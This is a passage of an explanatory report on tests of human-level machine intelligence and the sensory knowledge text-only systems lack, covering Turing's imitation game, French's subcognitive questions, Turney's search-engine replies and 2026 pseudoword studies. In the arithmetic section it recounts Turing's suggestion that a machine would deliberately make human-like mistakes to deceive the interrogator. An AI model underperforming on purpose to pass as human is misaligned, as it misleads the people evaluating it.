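# Tests of human-level intelligence and the sensory knowledge that text-only systems lack

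## What "human-level" and "text-only" mean

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, human-level intelligence is the ability to do intellectual work about as well as people do. Researchers have tested machines for it with conversation games, exams, puzzles and checklists of abilities. Because the people who designed these tests have bodies, many of the tests draw on knowledge that people gain by eating, listening and moving around. A text-only system is trained on and receives only written symbols, with no images, sound or other sensor data. It may fail a test because it reasons poorly or because it lacks senses, and it may pass by working out the answers or by copying them from people who can see and taste.

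Here are two questions. How many times does the tip of your tongue touch the roof of your mouth when you say "lemon"? If every cellist in an orchestra also plays the piano, and none of its pianists can drive, can any of the cellists drive?

Most people answer the lemon question by saying "lemon" and counting two touches of the tongue, one for the *l* and one for the *n*. This takes about two seconds and hardly any thought. A system with no mouth must work out the count from phonetics, using the facts that English speakers usually make *l* and *n* with the tongue tip against the ridge behind the upper teeth and *m* with the lips. The cellist question (the answer is no) only requires keeping track of who belongs to which group.

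A patient who has just left the dentist with a numb mouth may well get the lemon question wrong, but nobody would conclude that the injection had damaged her logic. We should be equally cautious about concluding that a text-only system reasons badly because it gets the question wrong. If the answer wasn't in the system's training text, a right answer may even be better evidence of reasoning in the system than in a healthy person, who doesn't need to reason to answer.

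### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing wanted to leave the body out of tests of machine intelligence from the start. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game.

The game begins with a man, a woman and an interrogator, who can't see the other two and knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator asks questions to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before. Most people now know a simpler version, the Turing test, in which a judge converses in text with a person and a machine and must say which is the person.

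The players type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator cannot use tone of voice to identify them. Turing's larger reason for using typed answers was that they draw a "fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise a machine for failing at beauty competitions or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Players may brag about their looks or strength, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration.

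Typing hides the players' bodies, but the interrogator can still ask about them. The first sample question in Turing's paper is about the length of X's hair, and the man lies that his is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches. To tell that lie, he has to know what a believable head of hair is like, and a machine in his place would have to know it too. The cognitive scientist Robert French later based a case against the test on this sort of knowledge, which people pick up by living in a human body.

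Turing guessed that the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions, and he thought a billion binary digits would be enough to play the imitation game well, "at any rate against a blind man". He wrote that we need not worry too much about legs and eyes when educating a machine, since Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, shows that education can take place wherever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But Keller is an awkward example for a text-only system, because she could touch, taste and smell, and her teacher reached her by spelling words into her hand.

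Turing also believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. An interrogator who was right 70 per cent of the time would still do clearly better than guessing, which gets 50 per cent. *The Turing Test*, an encyclopedia entry (Proudfoot, 2024), reports that some scholars treat this forecast as the scoring rule, while others want the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human. Still others compare the interrogator's accuracy with accuracy in the original game between a man and a woman. Turing worded the 70 per cent figure as a belief about future progress, which favours reading it as a forecast only. Whether a system has passed can depend on which of these standards is used.

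Turing raised an objection to the imitation game that bears directly on machines without senses. A man who tried to pass for a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does, and lose the game for that reason. Turing called this objection "a very strong one". He replied only that it need not trouble us if someone can build a machine that plays the game satisfactorily anyway.

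That reply is fair for machines that win the game, but it doesn't cover machines that lose. As Proudfoot describes the position, doing well in the game is sufficient for thinking but not necessary, and Turing recognised that an intelligent machine might do badly. A text-only system that reveals itself with a clumsy remark about sunburn has lost the game, but whether it thinks is still an open question.

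### As able as a person, or hard to tell from one

People who call a system "human-level" tend to conflate two properties. Human-level ability means doing tasks as well as people do, by any method and in any style. Humanlikeness is how closely a system's answers, including its errors, resemble people's answers.

In arithmetic, answering as a human would can differ from answering correctly. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after a pause of about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but it is a very human one, the result of forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column into the hundreds. Later in the paper, he considers the objection that an interrogator could unmask any machine by its "deadly accuracy" at sums. He replies that a machine programmed for the game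 would make mistakes on purpose, and would have to choose them carefully because a mechanical fault would probably produce the wrong sort of mistake.

A calculator that returns 105721 instantly, every time, is far beyond human level at addition, but in the imitation game its first answer would show that it is a machine. If it took thirty seconds and occasionally failed to carry a digit, it would do better at the game but score lower for correctness.

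A machine can seem humanlike without much ability, at least for a while. When Turing's imagined player is asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, it declines, saying "I never could write poetry." A person might well give that reply, and a machine can print it without being able to write poetry. A machine that answered every hard request with a believable excuse would resemble plenty of people but be able to do almost nothing.

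A patient interrogator would eventually catch that machine, so the two properties are related. Keeping up a human impression through a long conversation on any subject takes a great deal of ability, which is why Turing's game is appealing. The two properties differ most where machines are good at something that people are bad at, such as long sums, or where people know something through their bodies that a machine can only have read about.

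The meaning of "human-level" also depends on which human sets the level. Proudfoot points out that the game gets harder or easier for the machine with the age or linguistic ability of the person it plays against. Similarly, a system can match the average adult at chess and still play far worse than a club player.

### How a language model learns from text

The text-only systems in this report are language models. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, defines a language model strictly, as a neural network trained only to predict strings of text. A neural network is a program containing a very large number of values that are adjusted during training.

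To train a language model, software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the tokens so far, such as "She bit into the lemon and pulled a", and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the text, here "face". The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program slightly adjusts all the model's adjustable values in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then moves on to the next token. Large models repeat this trillions of times. To write something new, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

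The penalty contains no term for truth, so it rewards mimicry, which is producing the answers a person would give, right or wrong. If most people who write about a subject make the same mistake, the mistake is the best prediction. Rapaport passes on Rachel Meredith Kadel's remark that when you type in a question, you are really asking what a response to it would sound like. This fits a pure predictor well.

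After training a model to predict text, developers train it further. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for example, lists a later stage of training on instructions, on data about which answers people prefer, and on data for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Rewarding correct sums makes a model more likely to produce them, whether or not people get them right. Current chatbots are therefore trained both to imitate human writing and to solve problems, and it is often hard to tell which kind of training produced a given answer.

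A text-only system receives no light, sound, pressure, heat or smell. It has no muscles or joints through which to sense the position of its limbs, and it cannot pick up an object to examine it. It receives the word "lemon" as an entry in a numbered list, just as it receives "Tuesday". What it may lack is called grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for. Philosophers disagree about whether text alone can supply it.

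A text-only system receives the writing of people who had all or most of their senses. This writing contains an enormous amount of second-hand sensory reporting, in recipes, wine reviews, doctors' descriptions of kinds of pain, arguments about perfume and complaints about hotel mattresses. The record is lopsided because people write down what they find worth mentioning. For example, a diner will complain that the soup was too salty but won't usually mention that it was wet.

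### Three kinds of sensory knowledge

"Knowing what a lemon is like" could mean any of three things, and a text-only system stands differently towards each.

Sensory knowledge could mean knowing facts, such as that lemons are sour and usually yellow, with an oily, slightly bumpy peel. Sentences can state facts like these, so a system can learn them from text and a tester can check for them by typing a question. Experiments are needed to find out how many of them text conveys, and how accurately.

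It could also mean the skill of perceiving, such as telling a lemon from a lime by smell. People can have such a skill without being able to describe it, and they can't acquire it by reading about it. Typed questions can't test it directly either, because they can only describe the fruit, and using the skill requires smelling it.

Another kind of sensory knowledge is knowing what an experience is like, such as how something sour tastes. Turing discussed the example of enjoying strawberries and cream, which was among the things sceptics said no machine would ever do. He thought trying to build a machine that could enjoy them would be idiotic, but he allowed that the inability might matter indirectly, for example by making it harder for a person and a machine to be friends in the way two people can.

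Knowing facts about a sensation, being able to recognize it, and experiencing it are separate. A cook who loses her sense of smell after an infection keeps the facts about garlic and presumably remembers what it was like, but she can no longer tell by smell that it's burning. A colour sensor on a sorting line can separate red tomatoes from green ones, which is a narrow version of the skill, but hardly anyone supposes that it experiences red.

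Whether text-only systems lack sensory knowledge depends on whether the term means facts, skill or experience. They plainly know many of the facts. They lack the perceptual skill, since they receive no sensory input. A typed conversation can show very little about whether they have sensory experience, because a good enough mimic would describe the taste of a lemon in the same words whether or not it had ever tasted anything.

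### What current models take in

The leading models of late 2026 are multimodal rather than text-only, meaning that they also train on, or take in, images, sound or video. The extent varies by company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists text and images as inputs, text as output, and audio and video as unsupported. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also takes text and images and returns text, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

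Google's models accept more types of input. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* lists text, images, audio and video. The training data for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro also included all four. Google Cloud's *Google models* page advertises "multimodal understanding" for Neon, a version of the newer Gemini 4 family.

The inputs tend to be limited to text, images, audio and video. Google DeepMind (2026) presents Gemini Omni Flash, which generates video, as a step towards models that can create anything "from any input", but its inputs are these four. Google DeepMind (2026) lists the same four even for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model that reasons about physical space and objects for robots, and does not mention touch. A video of a hand squeezing a sponge shows the sponge giving way but not how hard it pushes back. Smell and taste do not appear in any of these documents. Some specialised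 robot-control models do learn from records of movement, but they are separate from the general models that take the well-known intelligence tests.

Text-only models still exist. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and *EU AI Act*, a website that compares these summaries, describes Microsoft's Phi-4 as text-only. Among the strongest systems, though, text-only is now a limiting case. Studying it shows most clearly what language can do without the senses, because it removes them completely.

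A system that takes a typed test is no longer necessarily text-only. A multimodal model that answers a typed question about the colour of lemons may be drawing on many photographs of them. For a question about their taste, it still has to rely on people's descriptions.

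## Robert French's case that passing the Turing test takes human experience, and the replies

Turing had the players type so that the interrogator would judge their minds, not their bodies. Robert French thinks typing cannot achieve this. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) accepts Turing's philosophical claim that any machine that passed the test would have to be intelligent. He rejects Turing's practical claim that people would soon be able to build such a machine, because he thinks only something that has experienced the world as people do could pass.

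If French is right, a text-only system will fail a well-run Turing test however well it reasons, so its failure would not show that it reasons badly.

### A test for flight that only seagulls pass

French begins with a parable about two philosophers trying to define flight on a large Nordic island where seagulls are the only animals that fly. They reject moving through the air as a definition because a thrown pebble does that, staying up because clouds and balloons do that, and having wings and feathers because penguins have both but can't fly. They then give up on definitions and borrow Turing's idea. They watch two radar screens, one tracking a real seagull and the other a supposed flying machine, and may run any experiment they like. If they can never tell which is which, they certify that the machine can fly.

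Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail this Seagull Test, but so do helicopters, jets, bats, hummingbirds and albatrosses. Perhaps only seagulls from that island would pass. This doesn't bother the philosophers, who said from the start that passing proves flight but that something could fail and still be able to fly.

French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, makes the same point with an imaginary committee that certifies people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock with their bare hands. Anyone who passed would certainly be strong, but nobody will ever pass.

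Both stories show that a test can be sound but useless. To show that this is true of Turing's test, French still needs questions that any person can answer easily but a machine without a human life cannot.

### Flugblogs, dry leaves and other subcognitive questions

French calls these questions subcognitive, meaning that the answers reveal the unconscious associations a person has built up through experience. For his examples, he assumes that the interrogator may poll people before the test, and that those people, the interrogator and the human player all come from the same culture, which the machine also pretends to come from. He also assumes that no computer will fall off a bicycle, smell sewage or taste strawberries in the foreseeable future, although he thinks one could in theory.

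His first example uses reaction times. In a lexical decision task, people see strings of letters and decide whether each one is a word. They recognise "butter" faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog", an effect called associative priming. French's interrogator runs this task on a group of people the day before the test and records their average times. Then she gives the same task to both players and sees whose times are closer to those averages.

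French thinks a programmer could not put the right associations in by hand. For example, people associate the steps of baking a cake, such as breaking the eggs, mixing in the flour and setting the oven, and the strength of each association reflects the order in which they do them. The programmer would have to set such strengths for every routine in human life.

The timing test is easy to defeat, though. Oppy and Dowe, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the Turing test, point out that the typed link exists to remove irrelevant giveaways, so the organisers could also hide response times. French expects critics to call the timing test unfair, and he moves on to questions that don't depend on response times.

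In the Neologism Rating Game, players rate how plausible made-up words are for particular uses, from 0 (completely implausible) to 10 (completely plausible). For example, they rate "Flugblogs" as the name of a new Kellogg's breakfast cereal and as the name for big air-filled bags worn on the feet to walk on water. They also rate "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear and for a glamorous film star.

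French thinks "Flugblogs" is a bad name for a cereal because the first syllable calls to mind "flub", "thug", "ugly" and "ugh", and the second calls to mind "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" contains "ugly" too, but it also suggests "snugly" and "cuddly", and as a name for a teddy bear it reminds people of the Ugly Duckling. People make these associations unconsciously, and they can't look them up because the words are invented.

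(One of them half exists now. Nobody had a blog in 1990, and today Flugblogs sounds like a company that hosts them. An interrogator who used French's list would need a fresh poll every few years.)

The Category Rating Game, which Douglas Hofstadter suggested to French, uses only ordinary words. Players rate how well one kind of thing serves as another, such as dry leaves as hiding places, banana splits as medicine, purses as weapons or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. No dictionary entry for "dry leaves" mentions hiding, but people who played in autumn leaves as children see the connection at once. French would give the leaves about 4 out of 10. He gives radios 3 or 4 as musical instruments, since they make sounds and John Cage once wrote a piece for them. He adds that the interrogator could ask for ratings of jokes, lines of poetry or advertising slogans.

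French uses the same judging rule throughout. The interrogator puts her questions, perhaps fifty to a hundred of them, to a sample of people and averages their answers. She then asks both players the same questions and picks the one whose answers are closer to the averages as the human. An earlier version, *Subcognitive Probing* (French, 1988), compared the players with a single assistant instead. Polling a group is more reliable, since one assistant may have unusual opinions. But the rule rewards typical answers, so a machine that predicted the averages perfectly would beat any real person.

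People may also agree less than French supposes. In their encyclopedia entry, Oppy and Dowe report that one of them thinks "Flugly" would be an entirely inappropriate name for a teddy bear, because it sounds like "fugly", a slang word at the college they both attended. They suspect that young children would be delighted to eat a cereal called Flugblogs. How good a grand piano is as a wheelbarrow surely depends on whether it has wheels, and a player who said so and refused to give a number might seem very human to many interrogators.

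### Eyes on knees, and why French would not ban these questions

French next imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Riding a bicycle, crawling on the floor, wearing long trousers and getting through a crowded hallway would all be very different for it. It would therefore form different associations, and French thinks a Turing test could detect the difference. Nobody believes that the position of the eyes is essential to intelligence, yet an intelligent being would fail the test because of it. The philosopher Donald Davidson came to a similar view. Turing had hoped for a sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, and Davidson replied, "There is no such line," as quoted in French's review *The Turing Test: The First 50 Years* (2000).

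French argues that banning subcognitive questions would not work, because nobody can separate them from the rest. "Rate pens as weapons," for example, looks like an ordinary question about familiar objects. An interrogator who threw out everything suspicious would end up asking for the capital of France or the number of sides of a triangle, which tests very little.

He also thinks that any intelligent system needs a layer of overlapping associations like these, though not necessarily human ones. Intelligent beings sort things into categories and draw analogies, and categories have blurry edges. Shoes aren't food, but they might become food to someone who hasn't eaten for ten days. A lecturer can promise an audience the Spanish Inquisition "for dessert", and everyone understands. Questions that test categorising and analogy will therefore also show whether the player's associations are human.

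This argument is persuasive for the free conversation that Turing had in mind, but less so for tests in general. A tester can explain the rules of an invented board game and ask for the best move, or ask whether any of the cellists can drive. These questions require reasoning, and the tester can check the answers without polling anyone. French would probably not object, since he recommends studying general intelligence through abilities such as learning new concepts and adapting old ones. He objects to using resemblance to people as the measure, and concludes that the Turing test guarantees "not [...] intelligence but [...] culturally-oriented human intelligence".

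The weak step in French's argument comes earlier, where he considers only two ways for a machine to get human associations: a programmer enters them, or the machine lives a human life. Entering them by hand won't work, because people can always make up new words. But a machine might also learn from the writing of people who have the associations, and then apply what it has learned to new cases. Oppy and Dowe similarly ask why a learning machine couldn't pick up the subcognitive abilities that children do as they learn language.

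Many of his 1990 questions also have little to do with the senses. Rating a name for a film star takes knowledge of films and names, and people write a great deal about both. The questions on the 2000 list depend more on bodily experience. Players have to rate the smell of a wet bath towel, and say whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like cold water on the head or like a foot waking up after being asleep.

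### Turney answers with a search engine

Peter Turney, a researcher at the National Research Council of Canada, tried to answer French's questions using only text. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), he used PMI-IR, a program he had built to find synonyms. It sends queries to a search engine, in this case AltaVista, which indexed about 350 million English web pages at the time.

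The program relies on pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [ p(*x* and *y*) / ( p(*x*) × p(*y*) ) ]

Here p(*x*) is the probability that a page contains *x*, and p(*x* and *y*) is the probability that it contains both. Suppose one page in 100 contains "teddy" and one in 50 contains "bear". If the words were unrelated, about one page in 5,000 would contain both, and the PMI would be zero. If one in 500 pages actually contain both, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 3.3.

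To find the best synonym for a word *x*, the program only has to rank the candidates. The logarithm doesn't affect the ranking, and p(*x*) is the same for every candidate, so Turney dropped both. This leaves p(*x* and *y*) / p(*y*), the share of pages containing the candidate *y* that also contain *x*. Most of his searches required the two words to be within ten words of each other. The method got 59 of 80 synonym questions (about 74 per cent) right on a test of English for foreign students. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5 per cent on the same questions.

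Turney had to turn French's questions into searches, and he saw the danger of adjusting the searches until the answers looked right. So he fixed each conversion in advance and allowed himself one try. AltaVista let users put an asterisk in place of up to five letters, so he searched for "Flu*" as a stand-in for names like Flugly. For the film star, he took the pages containing "actress" and "glamorous" and calculated the share in which a word matching "Flu*" appeared near "actress". He then converted the shares in each group to ratings on a linear scale, from 1 for the lowest to 10 for the highest.

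| Question | Pages with both terms | Pages searched | Share | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flugly for a glamorous Hollywood actress | 1 | 12,216 | 0.000082 | 1 |
| Flugly for an accountant in a W. C. Fields film | 4 | 21,682 | 0.00018 | 2 |
| Flugly for a child's teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 0.00083 | 10 |
| Banana peels as musical instruments | 1 | 2,998 | 0.00033 | 1 |
| Radios as musical instruments | 1,253 | 1,006,207 | 0.0012 | 4 |
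| Coconut shells as musical instruments | 5 | 1,880 | 0.0027 | 10 |

French had called Flugly a terrible name for an actress and a fine one for a teddy bear, and he had rated radios 3 or 4. Turney reports that colleagues found the answers human-like and that French seemed to agree.

For smells, the program compared how often each phrase appeared near "nice" and near "bad" on pages that mentioned smell:

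rating = 1 + 9 × p(nice) / ( p(nice) + p(bad) )

If neither word appeared, the rating was 5. Newly cut grass and freshly baked bread both got 10. The ocean got 7, with 270 pages for "nice" and 107 for "bad". A wet bath towel and a hospital corridor each got 5.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The scale forces one item in each group of three to score 1 and another to score 10, so the program could only get the order and the middle rating wrong. Guessing would put both groups in the right order one time in 36. The actress rating was based on a single page about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board, where the matching word was "Fluid". The 10 for cut grass also came from one page. The towel and the corridor got 5s because the program found no evidence either way, and only three pages mentioned a wet bath towel.

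Turney doesn't list the 421 pages for the teddy bear, but many of them presumably contained "Fluffy", which fits the search pattern. French had said that "Flugly" suits a teddy bear partly because it reminds people of "fluffy". If so, the program found in text one of the associations French was talking about.

Turney could compare his ratings only with an informal survey, although psychologists have since collected sensory ratings on a far larger scale. He claimed only to have shown that a machine without a body can give human-like answers to such questions. He agreed with French that the Turing test is too strong, because an alien intellect would fail it, and he thought building an intelligence unlike ours would be more exciting.

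### Lawyers, fathers and mothers

In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, French and Labiouse (2001) found it unclear why Turney would accept French's conclusion that the Turing test is too strong while rejecting his argument for it. But there are other reasons to think the test is too strong. Turing himself, for example, worried that machines would fail it because they were too different from people.

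Their experiments were a stronger objection. They asked both Turney's program and 26 students at Willamette University in Oregon to rate how much lawyers resemble various things. The students rated lawyers as most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. The program gave its highest ratings to computers, cats and telephones. It gave slimeballs 1.06 out of 10, slightly less than kangaroos at 1.17.

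French and Labiouse then had the program rate ten men's and ten women's names, first as names for a father and then as names for a mother. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The program rated "John" the best name for both. When it rated Jewish and Arab first names as names for Israeli ministers and for Palestinian ministers, the correlation was 0.98.

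The program fails because it counts which words appear near each other, not how they are related. Texts that mention fathers tend to mention mothers too, so a name that often appears near one word often appears near the other. Counting works well for synonyms because writers avoid repeating words. Someone describing a blunder will call it a mistake in the next sentence. Counting doesn't help with rating banana splits as medicine, because hardly anyone writes about the two together. People can still rate the pair, perhaps by remembering the ice cream they got after having their tonsils out.

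French and Labiouse also looked again at "Flugly". Turney had searched for "Flu*", which dropped the "gly" and so lost the "ugly" that spoils the name for an actress. The program would have given the same rating to "Fluviana", though Natalya Fluviana might be a very good name for a Hollywood actress.

These failures show that Turney's program was a poor mimic, but not that it failed for lack of a body. The fact that fathers are men can be learned from text without sight or smell, and so can the stereotype of the slimy lawyer. PMI-IR missed both because it did so little with its text. A language model trained to predict the next word has to do much more, since it will often predict badly after "her father, " if it treats John and Mary as equally likely. French and Labiouse doubted that more sophisticated counting would yield meaning and context. Current chatbots handle the names of fathers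 and mothers correctly, so more learning from text was enough for that example at least.

### The interrogator who keeps only the failures

French and Labiouse had another reply, which would apply even if a program could answer many subcognitive questions correctly. Their interrogator is very clever and keeps up with AI research, so she would know about the program. Before the test, she would put all her questions to it, cross out the ones it answered as people do, and use only the rest. They argue that subcognitive questions would no longer unmask the computer only if none were left on her list.

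This argument has some merit. Turney had answered eleven questions from an endless supply, and an impostor with eleven good answers prepared would soon be caught. Interrogators are supposed to look for weak points. If the test is meant to show whether anyone could ever tell the machine from a person, the interrogator should be as clever and well prepared as possible.

But French was claiming that passing the test takes human experience, and an interrogator who screens the questions beforehand can't help him show that, because the same method would make a person fail. Anna, for example, might answer a hundred rating questions in private and be close to the average on ninety of them. The interrogator would keep only the ten on which she is unusual, perhaps because she hates the smell of bread. In the test, Anna would face Ben, another person, whom nobody has screened. Ben would almost certainly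 be nearer the average on those ten questions, so an interrogator following French's rule would wrongly judge Anna to be the machine.

Nearly anyone would fail under this procedure, because it selects questions that the player gets wrong. It also changes the 1990 rule, under which players competed on how close they came to the averages over the whole list, so a program could miss some questions and still win. Now a program must match people on every question anyone can think of, which no person does. If one wrong answer is enough to sustain a claim, however many answers are correct, the claim is very hard to refute, and each success gives us less evidence about whether it is true.

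A fairer interrogator would use the first batch of questions only to form a guess. If the program did badly on questions about bodily sensations, for example, she would write new questions of that kind and put them to the program and to people she hadn't screened. If the program again did much worse than the people, its lack of a body would be a plausible explanation. If it did about as well as them, its poor results on the first batch were probably due to chance.

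### Fingers that won't separate

French's finger experiment is a good candidate for such a batch. It first appeared in *Peeking behind the screen*, and he used it again in 2012. Participants press their palms together with the fingers spread, and fold down both middle fingers so that the knuckles touch. They then try to separate each of the other pairs of fingertips in turn. The thumbs, index fingers and little fingers separate easily, but the ring fingers do not.

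A person can find this out in ten seconds, but in 2000 French thought that a machine without hands would need complete knowledge of the hand's muscles and a theory of how they move. He also proposed having each player put their nose to a mark on their own screen, which fixes where a person's blind spots fall. Letters would then flash at those places for the player to identify. A person would miss them, so a machine would have to know when to pretend to miss them. French admitted that intelligent people from other cultures, or with disabilities, would also fail a test of this sort, but he thought this didn't matter much if the only aim was to detect the computer.

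The finger question has the same weakness as counting the tongue's touches in "lemon". The experiment takes hands, but French has published the result, so a language model trained on his papers could repeat it. A model not trained on them could perhaps work out the result from an anatomy book, since bands of tissue link the tendons that straighten the middle and ring fingers. To test more than what a model can learn from text, the interrogator must invent a new experiment each time and keep it secret.

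By 2012 French had seen part of this problem. He reasoned that someone had almost certainly tried the finger experiment and might well have posted the result online. He also imagined recorders capturing all the words, sights and sounds in the lives of perhaps millions of people, and eventually touch and smell too, with software that could connect all of it. He no longer found it far-fetched that a machine might use such records to build a network of associations close enough to a person's to pass the test.

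This gives up French's central claim from 1990, that the machine must have lived as we do, because a machine with the records would be drawing only on other people's lives. It is still disputed how much the records must contain. Written text records the same lives in much less detail than the records French imagined, and experiments can investigate whether it is enough.

Later that year he took some of the concession back. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, French (2012) accepts that a computer with enough data could answer questions about people's feelings and reactions that it would have had no hope of answering ten years earlier. But he says there will always be thousands of "unfair" questions about the quirks of human bodies, and he remains convinced that no machine will pass the test in the foreseeable future. He recommends that people stop trying to build one that can. He would be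 happy with a computer that said it was a computer, asked him not to bring up pins and needles, and offered to discuss romantic poetry. He compares it to priests, who can give useful advice on marriage without having married.

### Made-up words in 2026

French's made-up words have turned out to be harder for language models than one might expect. In *Pseudowords as probes* (October 2026), Chen, Loca and colleagues tested five models on pseudowords, which are meaningless strings of letters that look like words of a language. They used two Italian experiments that Gatti and colleagues had earlier run on people, with 60 native speakers in each.

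In the first experiment, participants saw a real word and chose which of two pseudowords was closer to it in meaning. For example, they decided whether "alcolismo" (alcoholism) is more like "enfi" or "mavinchi". In the second, they saw a pseudoword and chose between two real words, deciding, for example, whether "troganerio" is more like a platoon or a town councillor. Each experiment had 50 trials. The researchers ran each model three times, took its majority answer on each trial, and checked how often this agreed with the choices of individual people, where guessing would give 50 per cent agreement.

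When both options were made-up words, the models agreed with people 48.5 to 58.8 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the instructions. Only one result was clearly above chance, and it became borderline when the researchers counted only the trials that every model had answered properly. fastText, a much simpler program that represents a word by adding up what it has learned about overlapping groups of letters, reached 66.3 per cent. When the options were real words, fastText got 58.1 per cent and the better models did about as well, the best reaching 59.7 per cent.

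People didn't agree with each other very much either. Their choices typically split about 71 to 29, so a program that always picked the most popular answer would have matched only around 70 per cent of individual choices. French was right that people share some reactions to words they have never seen, but many of these reactions are weak.

FastText, which learned from written text alone, matched people's choices more closely than any of the language models did, so the result is not evidence that the models needed ears or mouths. FastText had some advantage because the experimenters had used its own measure of similarity to choose the test items, but it still had to predict what people would pick.

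Chen and colleagues suggest that language models struggle partly because of how they split words into tokens. The rules for splitting depend on which strings of letters are common. GPT-4o's rules divide the pseudoword "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which happens to isolate a real Italian ending meaning "small", but they divide "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", which doesn't help. FastText uses all the overlapping pieces of a word, so it is more likely to include the useful ones. The researchers also suggest that most of the models struggled partly because they learned mainly from English. The one borderline success in the first experiment came from Minerva-7B, a small model trained with Italian as a primary language.

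The other four models were GPT-4o and o4-mini from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All five date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so they were roughly one and a half to two and a half years old when the study came out, and well behind the leading models of late 2026. GPT-4o and o4-mini can also process images, but that evidently wasn't enough for them to do well. The researchers also tried a prompt telling the models to answer as a native Italian speaker aged 19 to 34, but it made no significant difference.

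Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2025) got much better results with made-up words in an earlier study, *Iconicity in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 to invent words for the language of a fictional South American tribe, in which the sound of a word suggests its meaning. For "movement" it gave "Looana", explaining that long vowels and flowing consonants suit something continuous. The researchers then showed 672 Czech and German speakers pairs of these words and asked them to match each pair with its two meanings. The participants were more accurate than people are with real words from distant languages, which Czech speakers had matched correctly around 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both more accurate than the participants.

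GPT-4 had the advantage of guessing at words it had coined itself, but Claude did not. The two studies also used different kinds of words. GPT-4's words were meant to be suggestive, and it could draw on what people have written about onomatopoeia and poetry. The Italian pseudowords came from a program that only makes strings look Italian, so any hints of meaning were faint. The models seem to have learned the well-known links between sound and meaning from text, but the faint ones depend on details of spelling that tokens can hide.

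Giving a model audio input doesn't automatically fix this. About 95 per cent of people who hear the made-up words "bouba" and "kiki" match "bouba" to a rounded shape rather than a spiky one. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) tested eight speech models, which take in recorded speech, on judgements of this kind. The best reached barely half of the human ceiling, and the models did not use the sound features that guide people's choices, even though the recordings contained them.

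## Philosophical arguments about meaning without the senses

French argued that a machine without a human life would give the wrong answers. Several philosophers and linguists have argued that a machine without senses would mean nothing by its answers, even if they were right. If so, a text-only system could get full marks on every typed test without understanding any of it.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

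Suppose you want to learn Chinese and all you have is a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. You look up a character and find a string of other characters. You look those up and find more. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), compares this to a merry-go-round that never stops at what anything means. He thinks an adult who already speaks another language might just manage it, because codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on their own language and their knowledge of the world. Someone learning Chinese as a first language would have nothing to draw on, and Harnad thinks a computer that only manipulates symbols is in much the same position. Applied to text-only systems, his argument goes like this:

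1. A word means something to a system only if the system can connect it, directly or through other words, with the thing it stands for.
2. Text connects words only with more words.
3. A text-only system has nothing but text.
4. So its words mean nothing to the system itself, though they mean plenty to its readers.

Harnad argues that a word without its own link to the world can inherit its grounding from other words. For example, "zebra" can inherit its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", so someone who can pick out both should recognise the first zebra she meets once she has been told that a zebra is a striped horse.

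Harnad and his colleagues later worked out how far this inheritance can go. A reader who already understands a set of words can understand any word whose definition uses only those words, then any word whose definition uses only the enlarged set, and so on. In his blog post *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad reports that about 1,000 starting words are enough to reach every other word in the dictionary. The reader has to learn those starting words from something other than the dictionary.

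An anonymous correspondent in the same post suggests that language models borrow their grounding from the people who wrote their training text, much as blind people learn about colour from people who can see. Harnad replies that blind people build on words they have grounded through their other senses, and that language models have no such words.

That is a fair answer about blind people, but it assumes the first premise. A causal chain connects lemons to a language model's use of "lemon" through the people who have written about lemons. Harnad's test of grounding requires more than this, because the system must be able to tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. His argument is therefore about the skill of perceiving. Everyone agrees that a text-only system lacks this skill, but they disagree about whether meaning requires it.

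### From pen pals to robots

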